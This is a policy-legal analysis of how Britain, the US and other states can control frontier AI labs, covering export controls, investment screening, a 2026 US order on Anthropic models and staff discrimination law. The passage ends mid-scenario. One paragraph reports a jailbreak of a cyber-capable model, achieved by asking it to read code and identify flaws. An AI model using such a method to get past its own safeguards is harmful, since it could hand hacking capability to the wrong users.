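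Technology that is not on the list can still need a licence because of its intended use. According to Azman, a company must apply if it knows, has reason to believe or has heard from the government that the technology may be for weapons of mass destruction. If officials learned that a foreign buyer wanted a DeepMind biology model for such a weapons programme, they could therefore create a licence requirement by informing DeepMind, without first adding the model to the list.

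Sources disagree about whether other military uses are controlled. Azman writes that England, Scotland and Wales have no general control on such uses. The UK government's guidance, which is the safer authority, lists some arms embargoes and unauthorised military exports as grounds for requiring a licence, and SIPRI describes similar controls on military use in embargoed countries. Either way, the US is not under an embargo, so these controls would not prevent London staff from helping to adapt Gemini for the Pentagon.

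The government can extend end-use controls to new problems. In March, the trade minister told Parliament that ministers planned to control some unlisted exports to enforce sanctions (Bryant 2026, *Dual Use Goods and Technologies*). This, too, has little bearing on transfers between Google's own offices.

Even if ministers put model weights on the list, Google could probably still send them to the US. On 25 June 2026 the government issued an open licence for dual-use exports, which lets registered companies export without applying for each transfer. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the US, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the EU countries among the destinations, along with additions such as Singapore and South Korea. For the added countries, the licence excludes some sensitive items, including technology for developing software that breaks into computers.

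The new licence changed little for DeepMind. Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* explains that an older licence already covered the US and that the control lists stayed the same. Officials expect the new licence to save exporters more than 500 individual applications a year. It also shows how the government regards the destinations it covers, which include the home state of every lab with a large London office.

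To restrict transfers of Gemini to California, ministers would have to list the weights and also exclude them from the open licence. If they only listed the weights, Google would have to register, record the contents, date and recipient of each transfer out of Britain, and let inspectors check the records. Those records could still be useful, because AISI has no power to demand that information about an unreleased model. Breaking the licence conditions is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, although most cases end in a financial settlement.

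A strict licence could backfire. If London staff needed permission to share each important change to Gemini, Google's easiest response would be to take them off Gemini.

### Reviewing deals under the 2021 Act

Britain's investment screening law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, lets ministers review acquisitions that might threaten national security. It covers single assets as well as whole companies. Ministers can approve a deal, attach conditions, block it or order the buyer to sell.

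AI is one of 17 sectors in which a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company's shares or votes. A deal completed without approval is void. For now, under the 2021 regulations, the AI sector includes only companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A frontier lab whose models analyse video and look for software flaws would probably qualify.

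The UK government's consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, promised in March 2026 to revise this definition to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems, excluding those that merely use licensed AI or adapt it for routine business. Officials are also reconsidering which kinds of AI testing to include. In September, RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* described the changes to the sectors as still subject to legislation. The revised definition should cover DeepMind at least as clearly as the old one.

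The Act applies to indirect purchases too. If another American company bought OpenAI, it would also gain control of OpenAI's British subsidiary, and ministers could review that part of the deal. But few reviews end in an order. According to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), the government cleared 95.6% of the notifications it reviewed in the latest year without further action and called in the rest, about 4.4%, for a closer look.

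Ministers do call in deals with American buyers. RUSI found that buyers linked to the US featured in 23% of the deals called in during 2025–26, compared with 30% for China and 52% for the UK. A deal can count towards more than one country. The government issued nine final orders that year, of which one blocked a deal and the other eight attached conditions. In one 2025 order, it required the American-owned buyer of Oxford Nanoscience, a maker of very low-temperature research equipment, to keep manufacturing in and supplying from the UK. That order would be a more useful precedent than any outright block for a minister who wanted to keep DeepMind's research in London.

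The Act also covers deals for ideas, information and techniques with economic value, such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets, if someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK or to supply people there. A buyer may have to notify the government of a company deal, but not of a deal for these assets. Ministers can still call an asset deal in for review, usually within six months of learning about it and no later than five years after it happened.

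The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act concerned university technology. In 2022 the University of Manchester planned to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. These sensors process images on the same chip that captures them. The university would have kept its intellectual property, but the company could have used it to develop and sell products. Ministers blocked the licence because the technology might have military uses. Azman concludes that a licence for an AI model or a dataset can be an acquisition under the Act, even if no company changes hands.

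The 2025–26 block also concerned assets. Versarien, a British graphene company, had planned to transfer equipment and intellectual property to a Chinese-backed venture. The recipient in the Manchester case was also linked to China, so neither order shows how ministers would treat a transfer between Google companies.

### Moving a DeepMind project to California

Transfers within a corporate group can fall under the Act even when the same parent owns both companies. Cripps' *Why that group restructuring might not be as straightforward as you think* warns that even a straightforward reorganisation in a sensitive sector can be delayed by a few weeks. The government has promised to exempt certain reorganisations, but Travers Smith, another law firm, lists this among the reforms still to come, and Cripps does not expect a blanket exemption.

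Suppose DeepMind Technologies owned the rights to a new method for training AI agents, and Google wanted to transfer them to an affiliate in California. The Act would apply in several steps:

1. **Is it an asset under the Act?** Yes, if the method has economic value and people use it in connection with work in Britain.
2. **Does the affiliate gain control?** It does if it gains the right to use the method, or to use it more than before. If it already had unlimited use under a group agreement, Google could argue that only the name on the paperwork had changed. But the affiliate might also gain the power to decide who else may use the method, which would count as control.
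3. **Must Google notify anyone?** No, because this is a transfer of an asset. Google could complete it first and wait to see whether ministers objected. It could also notify voluntarily to avoid the risk of a later order.
4. **Can ministers intervene?** They would have to suspect a risk to national security. Losing jobs or prestige would not be enough. They might argue that Britain would lose assured access to a method that its intelligence agencies need.
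5. **How long would a review take?** The government first has 30 working days to decide whether to call in a notified deal. A full assessment takes up to 30 more, which ministers can extend by 45.
6. **What could they order?** They could block the transfer or allow it on conditions, such as keeping a complete copy of the code in Britain and continuing the research there. The order must be proportionate to the security risk.

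The order could apply to conduct abroad by British companies and by foreign companies that do business in Britain, so Google would have reason to comply. But a ban on transferring ownership would do little about knowledge that engineers in California already have. They may have had the code since the day the London team wrote it, and it would be hard to check whether they had obeyed an order to stop using it.

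This example assumes that DeepMind Technologies owns the method. Its 2024 accounts suggest that it may often not own the methods it develops, because all its turnover came from research for other Alphabet companies. Contracts for such research usually give ownership of the results to the company that pays. If Google LLC owned the method from the start, Google would have nothing to transfer out of Britain, and ministers would have no acquisition to review.

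The accounts show who pays, but the contract that settles ownership is private. The value of the company's assets doesn't show who owns the research either, because accounting rules usually keep in-house research off the balance sheet. However, DeepMind Technologies applied in its own name for patents on its methods for predicting protein structures, so it has owned at least some of its work. Officials considering using the Act would first need to see the group's research contracts.

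### Could Britain undo the 2014 sale?

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million. Ministers can't review that purchase under the 2021 Act, which covers only deals completed on or after 12 November 2020. The government set the cut-off at the day after it introduced the bill in Parliament, so that buyers could not rush deals through before it became law.

British ministers can reverse later deals. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, took full control of Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport, Wales. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the business, and Vishay, an American company, bought it in 2024. If Google had bought DeepMind in 2021, ministers could have considered a similar order.

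In 2014 the British government had weaker powers. It could intervene in mergers on national security grounds under an older law, but generally only if the target's British turnover or the two companies' combined share of a market was large enough. DeepMind sold almost nothing, and *Should we break up Google DeepMind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is why American, European and British regulators did not examine Google's purchase of it. The post calls for a review of the purchase and of DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab.

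The 2023 merger falls after the cut-off. If it involved transferring assets between Alphabet companies, the five-year limit has not yet expired. But the merger was widely reported, and ministers would have to explain why the six-month limit had not started then. They might argue that they knew about the merger but not about a particular transfer of intellectual property. Even if that argument succeeded, they could reverse only the transfer, not Google's ownership of DeepMind.

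British politicians barely noticed Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, found one mention of DeepMind in that year's parliamentary debates, months after the sale. In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the investor Ian Hogarth, who later became chair of AISI, asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale and whether the government should buy DeepMind from Google and make it independent again.

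Hogarth's case rested on his prediction that AI would affect every part of the economy and become a strategic resource, with countries competing for talent, computing power and data. A country in that competition would want its best lab to answer to its own institutions. Much of the prediction has come true. Google gave critics of the sale a new example when it moved control of Gemini to California in the summer of 2026. ThePrint's *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* argued in August that governments should care about foreign takeovers because of jobs, "especially the top job and where it's based".

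The AI Now Institute agrees that Hogarth's essay was prescient but draws a different lesson. In its account, British governments have used DeepMind as proof that the country is an AI power while worrying that the lab is foreign-owned. Both attitudes treat frontier research as the measure of success. Ministers liked to point to Britain's 7.2% share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers, but without DeepMind it would have been 1.9%, according to 2023 figures quoted by the institute. The institute believes that competing for rank distracted governments from deciding what AI should do for the British economy.

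The strongest reply to Hogarth is that an independent DeepMind would have needed someone else to pay for its computers and researchers. The AI Now Institute notes that DeepMind gave access to computing power as a reason for selling. Alphabet paid £1,325 million for research in 2024, more than three times what Google paid to buy DeepMind. If the sale had been blocked, DeepMind might have stayed British but much smaller, or it might have found American investors a few years later, as many other British AI companies did.

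Since then, ministers have tried to gain influence without discouraging foreign owners. In the spring 2026 speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall described AI sovereignty as securing "greater control and greater leverage" in the areas that matter most, and also welcomed inward investment. A government with that policy would need a very good security reason to interfere with how Google organises DeepMind.

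### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

The Netherlands recently tried to stop Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia, from moving Nexperia's technology abroad. Nexperia, which had to sell the Newport factory, has its headquarters in Nijmegen. It makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in very large numbers.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential goods in an emergency. No government had used it in this way before. Karremans said that Nexperia's management had serious failings and that Europe might lose vital technology. The order barred Nexperia for a year from moving assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without the minister's permission. It did not nationalise the company, and the factories could carry on as normal.

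In a separate court case alongside the order, other Nexperia executives asked the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, which handles disputes inside companies, to intervene. In early October the court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. Wingtech still owned the shares but could no longer vote with them.

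China retaliated on 4 October by banning exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of the output to China, where workers cut up the wafers and packaged the chips. China therefore controlled a stage of production that the company could not quickly replace, even though the Dutch minister controlled the headquarters. Within weeks Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and European carmakers were warning of shortages.

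Nexperia's Chinese arm told its staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and the headquarters stopped sending it wafers. China began to allow some exports in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 19 November Karremans suspended the order after seven weeks, calling the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

The court's measures outlasted the minister's. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang out of the company. By then the European and Chinese halves were operating largely as separate businesses.

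The Dutch government froze Nexperia's headquarters and may have kept some technology in Europe, but its order also helped to split the company it wanted to protect. A British order against DeepMind would face a similar but worse problem. Nexperia's European factories could keep making wafers without China, whereas DeepMind's London researchers can't train a frontier model without Google's computers. Google could cut off their access itself, without a government retaliating on its behalf.

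The home state would also react differently. China was defending a company that the Dutch already saw as a security risk, whereas Britain would be acting against its closest intelligence partner, which also supplies most of the AI models British people use.

### What would Britain get if it took over DeepMind?

No minister has proposed that Britain take over DeepMind, but one reader of a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, commented that Britain has some "nuclear options" for doing so because the company is still registered in the UK.

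The UK Parliament has the legal power to stop a lab's work or ownership from leaving. In April 2025 it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day, which let ministers direct British Steel without first buying it. The government wanted to stop the company's Chinese owner from closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. A similar Act could let ministers direct DeepMind Technologies, or transfer its shares to the state.

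Google could claim compensation under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects companies' property as well as people's. The amount would be hard to set, because DeepMind's only customers are its owner's other businesses. Google would value the London team by what it adds to Gemini, but a buyer that didn't own Gemini would pay much less.

The table shows what a law that took only the shares of DeepMind Technologies would bring with it.

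| Asset | Would Britain hold it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The British company and its bank accounts | Yes | The shares carry control of everything the company owns. |
| Its records and the patents in its name | Yes | But Google may have rights to use the patents, or may already have moved them to another company. |
| The right to payment for research | Only on paper | Alphabet companies provide all the turnover and could stop ordering research. |
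| The researchers | No | Other Alphabet companies employ them. |
| Platform 37 | No | The building is Google's headquarters, which DeepMind shares with other teams. |
| The computers that train Gemini | No | Google runs them, mostly in the US. |
| Gemini's weights | Probably not | Google controls the servers, and probably owns the model under its research contracts. |
| Google's AI chips, software and customers | No | They belong to the rest of the group. |

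A more careful law would name the companies that employ the staff and transfer the employment contracts to the new owner. It could also order Google to hand over a working copy of Gemini. British courts could enforce that order only against Google's property in Britain. Google would have to choose between its British business and exclusive control of its best model, and the US government would probably tell it not to comply.

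Moving the employment contracts would not guarantee that anyone stayed. Employees can object to a new employer, and under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 no court can force an employee to work. Rival labs have offices within walking distance of King's Cross and would start recruiting the researchers on the first day. To keep them, the government would have to match their pay, much of which is probably in Alphabet shares, and give them enough computing power to continue their work.

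## What happens when US law reaches staff in a foreign office?

In June 2026 the US government used export law to bar foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from two of the company's models.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, three days before the order, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* (2026). Fable is a version of Mythos 5, a model so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. Fable had safeguards meant to stop the public from using this ability.

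Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, it involved asking the model to read a body of code and identify the flaws, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials about it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and thought people could get similar results from rival models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

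An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

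The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, spent the weekend trying to get an exemption for the UK. A source close to President Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), foreign cyber defenders who worked with the US also lost access.

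On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. For a few days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use the model with the stronger hacking capabilities without a licence, but still needed one for the version with safeguards.

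Lutnick lifted the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Not everyone abroad benefited equally, because Mythos 5 was cleared for release to US organisations, according to *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026).

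### Which employees lost access?

The first letter had two tests, one for the model's destination and one for the person who would use it. An employee who failed either test needed a licence.

| Employee | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in San Francisco | No | The model stays in the US, with a US citizen. |
| French citizen in San Francisco on a work visa | Yes | The employee is a foreign person. |
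| French citizen in San Francisco with a green card | No | US export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons. |
| French citizen in London | Yes | The employee fails both tests. |
| US citizen in London | Yes, on the letter's wording | The model goes to a destination outside the US. |

On that reading, the order covered everyone in Anthropic's London office. At the time, the *New York Times*, as quoted by DW, called the order "unusually expansive" because it could prevent staff in allied countries such as Canada and the UK from using the models.

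Little is publicly known about how the order affected work in London, Zurich or Tokyo. NDTV's *US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting, describes managers giving employees several different explanations, but it doesn't name an office abroad. The effect probably depended on the job. A salesperson could have demonstrated an older model for two weeks, but someone whose job was to test Mythos 5 would have been unable to do so until 26 June.

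Other labs had been worried about such a ban before the letter. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that officials had suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of Trump's 2 June executive order on AI. The Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that the labs were still working to protect their foreign researchers' role in developing the most advanced models when Lutnick acted. No agreement on those researchers appears to be public. The restriction OpenAI is known to have accepted that month applied to customers. The government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

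The government has maintained the threat of export controls. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and mentioned past limits on foreign nationals' use of a technology. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) also reports Michael's account that in June Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw the model.

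A second order could be harder on foreign staff than the first. In June Americans lost access to the models too, so American companies had their own reasons to complain. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. A lab that can sort people by nationality can cut off only foreigners, which would make a long ban easier to sustain politically.

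### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company, usually in private, that it needs a licence for exports that previously didn't require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often used them to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter was the first to apply to every foreigner in the world.

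It was also a sharp change for Britain, because in April 2024 the Commerce Department had removed most of its licence requirements for exports to the UK and Australia as part of the AUKUS defence partnership.

The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But Lutnick used a rule about particular countries to restrict people from all countries, including Britain.

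In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, raised another possible defect. They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires, before treating the models as an emerging technology.

Restrictions on foreign employees rest on the idea of a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a French citizen on a work visa, American law treats this as an export to France, even though nothing leaves the building. Sending the same code to London is an ordinary export to Britain. If the London office then shows it to a French colleague, that can be a deemed re-export to France. Commerce's regulations usually make an exception when the employee comes from a close ally and the employer is already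 allowed to have the technology. Lutnick's letter covered any foreign person, including citizens of close allies such as France.

Letting a foreigner use a model is much less clearly an export. A customer types a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the bureau control remote access. This suggests that the bureau does not already have that power.

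The government's best reply is probably that enough remote access might transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to something like its source code. It is hard to see why the risk of distillation should be treated differently.

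These arguments help customers more than researchers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concedes that access to the weights is probably a release of technology, and researchers may also see source code and training methods that customers do not. A court could therefore rule that chatting with Fable is not an export while leaving intact much of the government's power over a London research team.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that some of a model's outputs are themselves controlled technology, such as the answers an employee gets when testing whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon. The lab might then need a licence for those answers even if it needed none for the model.

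### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, brought the first court challenge. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and lost access along with everyone else. On 23 June it sued in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order, and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

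Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. No ruling appears to have become public since. The government can now argue that the judge has nothing left to cancel. Legion could reply that a defendant can't escape a ruling by voluntarily stopping conduct it remains free to resume, and Michael's comments in October would support that argument.

The 2018 Act also makes a challenge harder, because it exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. Legion would therefore need to show that the department acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable. Until a court decides the question, a lab with an office in London has to assume that another such letter would be valid.

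### A French researcher in London

Suppose a French citizen tests unreleased models at a US lab's London office. The US government issues a new letter, and the lab obtains a licence that covers only its British and American staff there. The lab disables the French researcher's account and gives the work to a British colleague.

This would probably break British law. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers from treating workers worse because of race, which section 9 defines to include nationality. The researcher has lost the main tool of the job, and perhaps a promotion, because they are French.

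An employer can't justify direct race discrimination by having a good reason for it. In 2009 the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled against Amnesty International, which had refused to appoint an employee of northern Sudanese origin as its Sudan researcher because it feared for her safety and its own reputation for impartiality. The tribunal accepted that Amnesty meant well but still found that the refusal was discrimination. A lab that cut off a French researcher for fear of American prosecutors would be in a similar position.

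The Act contains some exceptions that the lab could try:

- **The job requires it.** An employer may insist on a particular nationality if this is a genuine requirement of the work and the rule is proportionate. The lab could argue that only someone covered by the licence can do the testing. The researcher would ask why the lab hadn't applied for a licence that included French staff.
- **The law requires it.** Schedule 23 excuses nationality discrimination that British legislation requires. American export law does not count. However, the schedule also covers arrangements approved by a British minister, so ministers could protect the lab by approving its access rules.
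- **National security.** Section 192 allows proportionate acts to safeguard national security. Parliament presumably meant Britain's security, but in a 2001 deportation case the House of Lords accepted that threats to other countries can endanger Britain indirectly. A tribunal might extend that reasoning to a model that helps hackers. It would be harder to extend it to a ban on French citizens in particular.

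The lab would have a better chance if the licence used a test other than nationality alone. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court considered a benefits rule that British citizens could meet more easily than other EU citizens, and treated it as indirect discrimination. An employer can justify indirect discrimination if its rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Avoiding a serious crime under American law might be such an aim, though British courts don't seem to have decided this.

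The June order itself would be difficult to challenge as discrimination in London. It covered all destinations outside the US, so an American in the same office would also have needed a licence, and the French researcher couldn't easily claim that nationality made the difference. A lab worried about the Equality Act could likewise cut off the whole London team. That would protect it from the French researcher's claim but do far more damage to the office.

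British defence companies faced the same conflict long before AI companies did. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on military technology, still apply to American designs once they are in a foreign factory. US officials could approve a project on condition that employees of certain nationalities were kept off it, and they sometimes considered country of birth as well as current nationality. A British company risked a discrimination claim if it complied and the loss of American parts if it refused. Companies in Australia asked state tribunals for exemptions from discrimination law, but Britain's Equality Act has no similar procedure.

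The US eventually reduced the conflict by changing its own rules, so no British court had to decide which country's law should prevail. Since 2011, section 126.18 of ITAR has let approved foreign companies share some technology with employees of other nationalities if the host government has cleared them or the company has screened them for close ties to certain countries.

A tribunal could award the French researcher compensation, which has no upper limit in discrimination cases, but it couldn't restore an account that the parent company controls from California. Because breaking American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, almost any lab would cut off the researcher's access and pay the compensation.

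### Vetting staff instead of excluding them

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that frontier labs adopt something like the 2011 solution. Each lab would write a technology control plan, which sets out who may use which technology and on what conditions. Aerospace and chip companies have used such plans for decades.

The amount of vetting would depend on how much damage a person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. Someone testing unreleased models for dangerous skills would also answer questions about travel, finances and contacts abroad. The few people able to copy model weights or disable safeguards would face the closest checks, which would continue throughout their employment.

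Labs would also record employees' prompts to a model and the model's outputs. A record of who opened which file may be enough for an aerospace company, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, so a lab needs to know what the model produced for each user.

One reason to vet foreign staff rather than ban them is recruitment. According to figures cited by Just Security, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. A ban on all foreigners would exclude many of the people who build the models, and some would leave for competitors abroad. A ban would also be a crude security measure, because an American with large debts may be a greater risk than a French citizen with none.

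But vetting wouldn't remove nationality from the rules. Commerce has licence exceptions that cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, but no equivalent for Chinese citizens. Under ITAR, US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Labs would have to keep some Chinese researchers away from tests that might produce weapons information, however trustworthy they were. If a London office did this, the Equality Act problem would return for a smaller group.

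Questions about foreign contacts could also disadvantage some nationalities more than others. A Chinese researcher, for example, is more likely than a British one to have family in China and visit regularly. The disadvantage would probably be indirect discrimination, which the lab could defend by showing that the checks were proportionate to the access involved. It would be in a much stronger position than a lab that had banned everyone of certain nationalities.

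A system modelled on section 126.18 would give the host state a role. If Washington accepted British security clearance for access to frontier models, labs would need British officials to clear their London staff. Ministers could ask for something in return, such as earlier access for AISI. But British clearance often requires several years' residence in the UK, so it would not help a researcher who had just arrived from Paris.

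### Could Britain forbid a lab to obey?

British ministers have a more confrontational option in the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which is a blocking statute. Such a law forbids or restricts obeying another state's orders within the country that passed it. Parliament passed the Act mainly because of American antitrust cases against British companies.

Ministers can use the Act against foreign controls on international trade that threaten British trading interests and apply to conduct outside the foreign country by people who do business in Britain. They can require businesses in Britain to report such controls and can forbid them to comply. The penalty for disobeying is a fine. In Switzerland, certain acts on behalf of a foreign state are crimes even without a minister's direction.

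Britain used the Act against American export controls in 1982. The Reagan administration was trying to stop the Soviet Union from building a gas pipeline to western Europe, and extended its ban on supplying equipment to cover the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. John Brown Engineering, in Clydebank, had a contract to supply turbines containing rotors made by General Electric. In August British ministers ordered John Brown and three other companies to ignore the American ban, and John Brown shipped its first turbines in September. The administration punished the company by restricting its access to American technology, but lifted the pipeline controls in November.

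A US licence requirement for a lab's London staff would fit the UK's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 fairly well. The requirement controls trade, it covers what a British subsidiary does with a model in London, and losing the best models could clearly harm British business. Ministers could direct the subsidiary not to cut off a French researcher's access to the model.

The direction would probably achieve nothing. John Brown could defy Washington because it had some of the American rotors in Scotland, but a London lab reaches its models through accounts that the parent can close from San Francisco without anyone in Britain doing anything. The 1980 Act does not cover the parent's decision to close those accounts, because the Act concerns measures applied to conduct outside the US. An American company also cannot commit an offence under the Act by acting outside Britain.

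The reporting power looks more useful. Ministers could have used it in June to require British subsidiaries to disclose any American restrictions on their staff, and would then have known which teams in London had stopped work. A direction could also forbid British managers from carrying out their part of an American order, such as sorting employees by nationality, but the parent company could still close every account in the office.

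The Act would matter more if the subsidiary ran its own copy of a model on computers in Britain. Staff could keep using that copy after the parent company in California closed their accounts, provided they had the passwords and encryption keys. A British direction would then legally require the subsidiary to keep the model running. But the subsidiary's managers would still work for a parent facing prosecution in the US, and the US could cut off updates, chips and technical support.

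### Would a ban lead allies to build their own models?

Running American frontier models on British computers is also the first recommendation in a paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, who want to protect Britain against a "foreign kill switch". They also want Britain to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The university's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises their response to the June order.

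Woodward and Rogoyski warn the US that cutting off its allies could create competitors, and give satellite navigation as an example. The possibility that Washington would deny access to GPS helped persuade Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The US lost some of its control over a technology it had dominated, and its allies spent billions duplicating a system that already worked.

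Galileo is a good comparison for motive but a weaker one for cost. It was expensive and took well over a decade, but its satellites can work for years after launch. A frontier model can fall behind within months, so a European rival would need new chips, data and researchers almost continuously. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think it is almost impossible to compete directly with the US and China. They recommend that Britain invest in the AI skills it can afford and spend more on basic cyber security.

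A ban could still push allies towards models whose weights anyone can download, many of which are Chinese. According to the paper, these may not be a safe alternative either, because the US has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it asked allies to do the same, Washington would control both their main supply and their backup.

Local copies of American models have a similar weakness. An American lab would have to send the weights to Britain, and Washington could require a licence for that too. A British data centre could protect users from a sudden shutdown only if the US had already let the weights leave. This makes the proposed agreement between governments more important than the data centre. In June Britain had no such guarantee, and Starmer had to ask for an exemption after the models had become unavailable.

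## How do Switzerland, Canada and Japan compare with Britain?

Britain's 1980 blocking statute has no effect until a minister issues a direction. Swiss law applies without one, so a US official who questions a researcher in Zurich can commit a crime there. Canada's most unusual power is over foreign companies that open offices there, and Japan's strongest rules protect employees.

### Swiss law on foreign investigators

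In 1935 a Gestapo agent lured Berthold Jacob, a German Jew living in exile, into a trap and abducted him from Switzerland. The Swiss government responded with an emergency decree against foreign agents. *Article 271 (1) of the Swiss Criminal Code* (Fischer and Hondius, 2022) explains how that decree became the present law.

Article 271 now creates legal problems for lawyers as well as spies. The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), in droit-bilingue.ch's English text, punishes anyone who, without permission, carries out acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory that "are the responsibility of a public authority". The maximum sentence is normally three years in prison, and serious cases carry at least one year. Helping someone else do this is also a crime.

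Swiss law determines which activities are reserved for public authorities. American lawyers routinely collect documents and question witnesses themselves before a trial. In Switzerland that is a court's job, so a private lawyer who does it for a foreign case may be performing an official act without authorisation.

The Swiss courts have applied this to people who were not foreign agents in the ordinary sense. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a Zurich lawyer who had interviewed bank employees for a client involved in criminal proceedings in Australia. In 2021 it upheld a criminal penalty for the chairman of a Swiss asset management firm, who had given the US Justice Department 109 customer files while negotiating a non-prosecution agreement. The files contained information about third parties, which he was not free to hand over.

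### Interviewing a researcher in Zurich

Suppose the US government issues another order like the one of June 2026, and the Commerce Department suspects that a lab's Zurich office has ignored it. An investigator flies to Zurich to question a researcher about who has been using the model.

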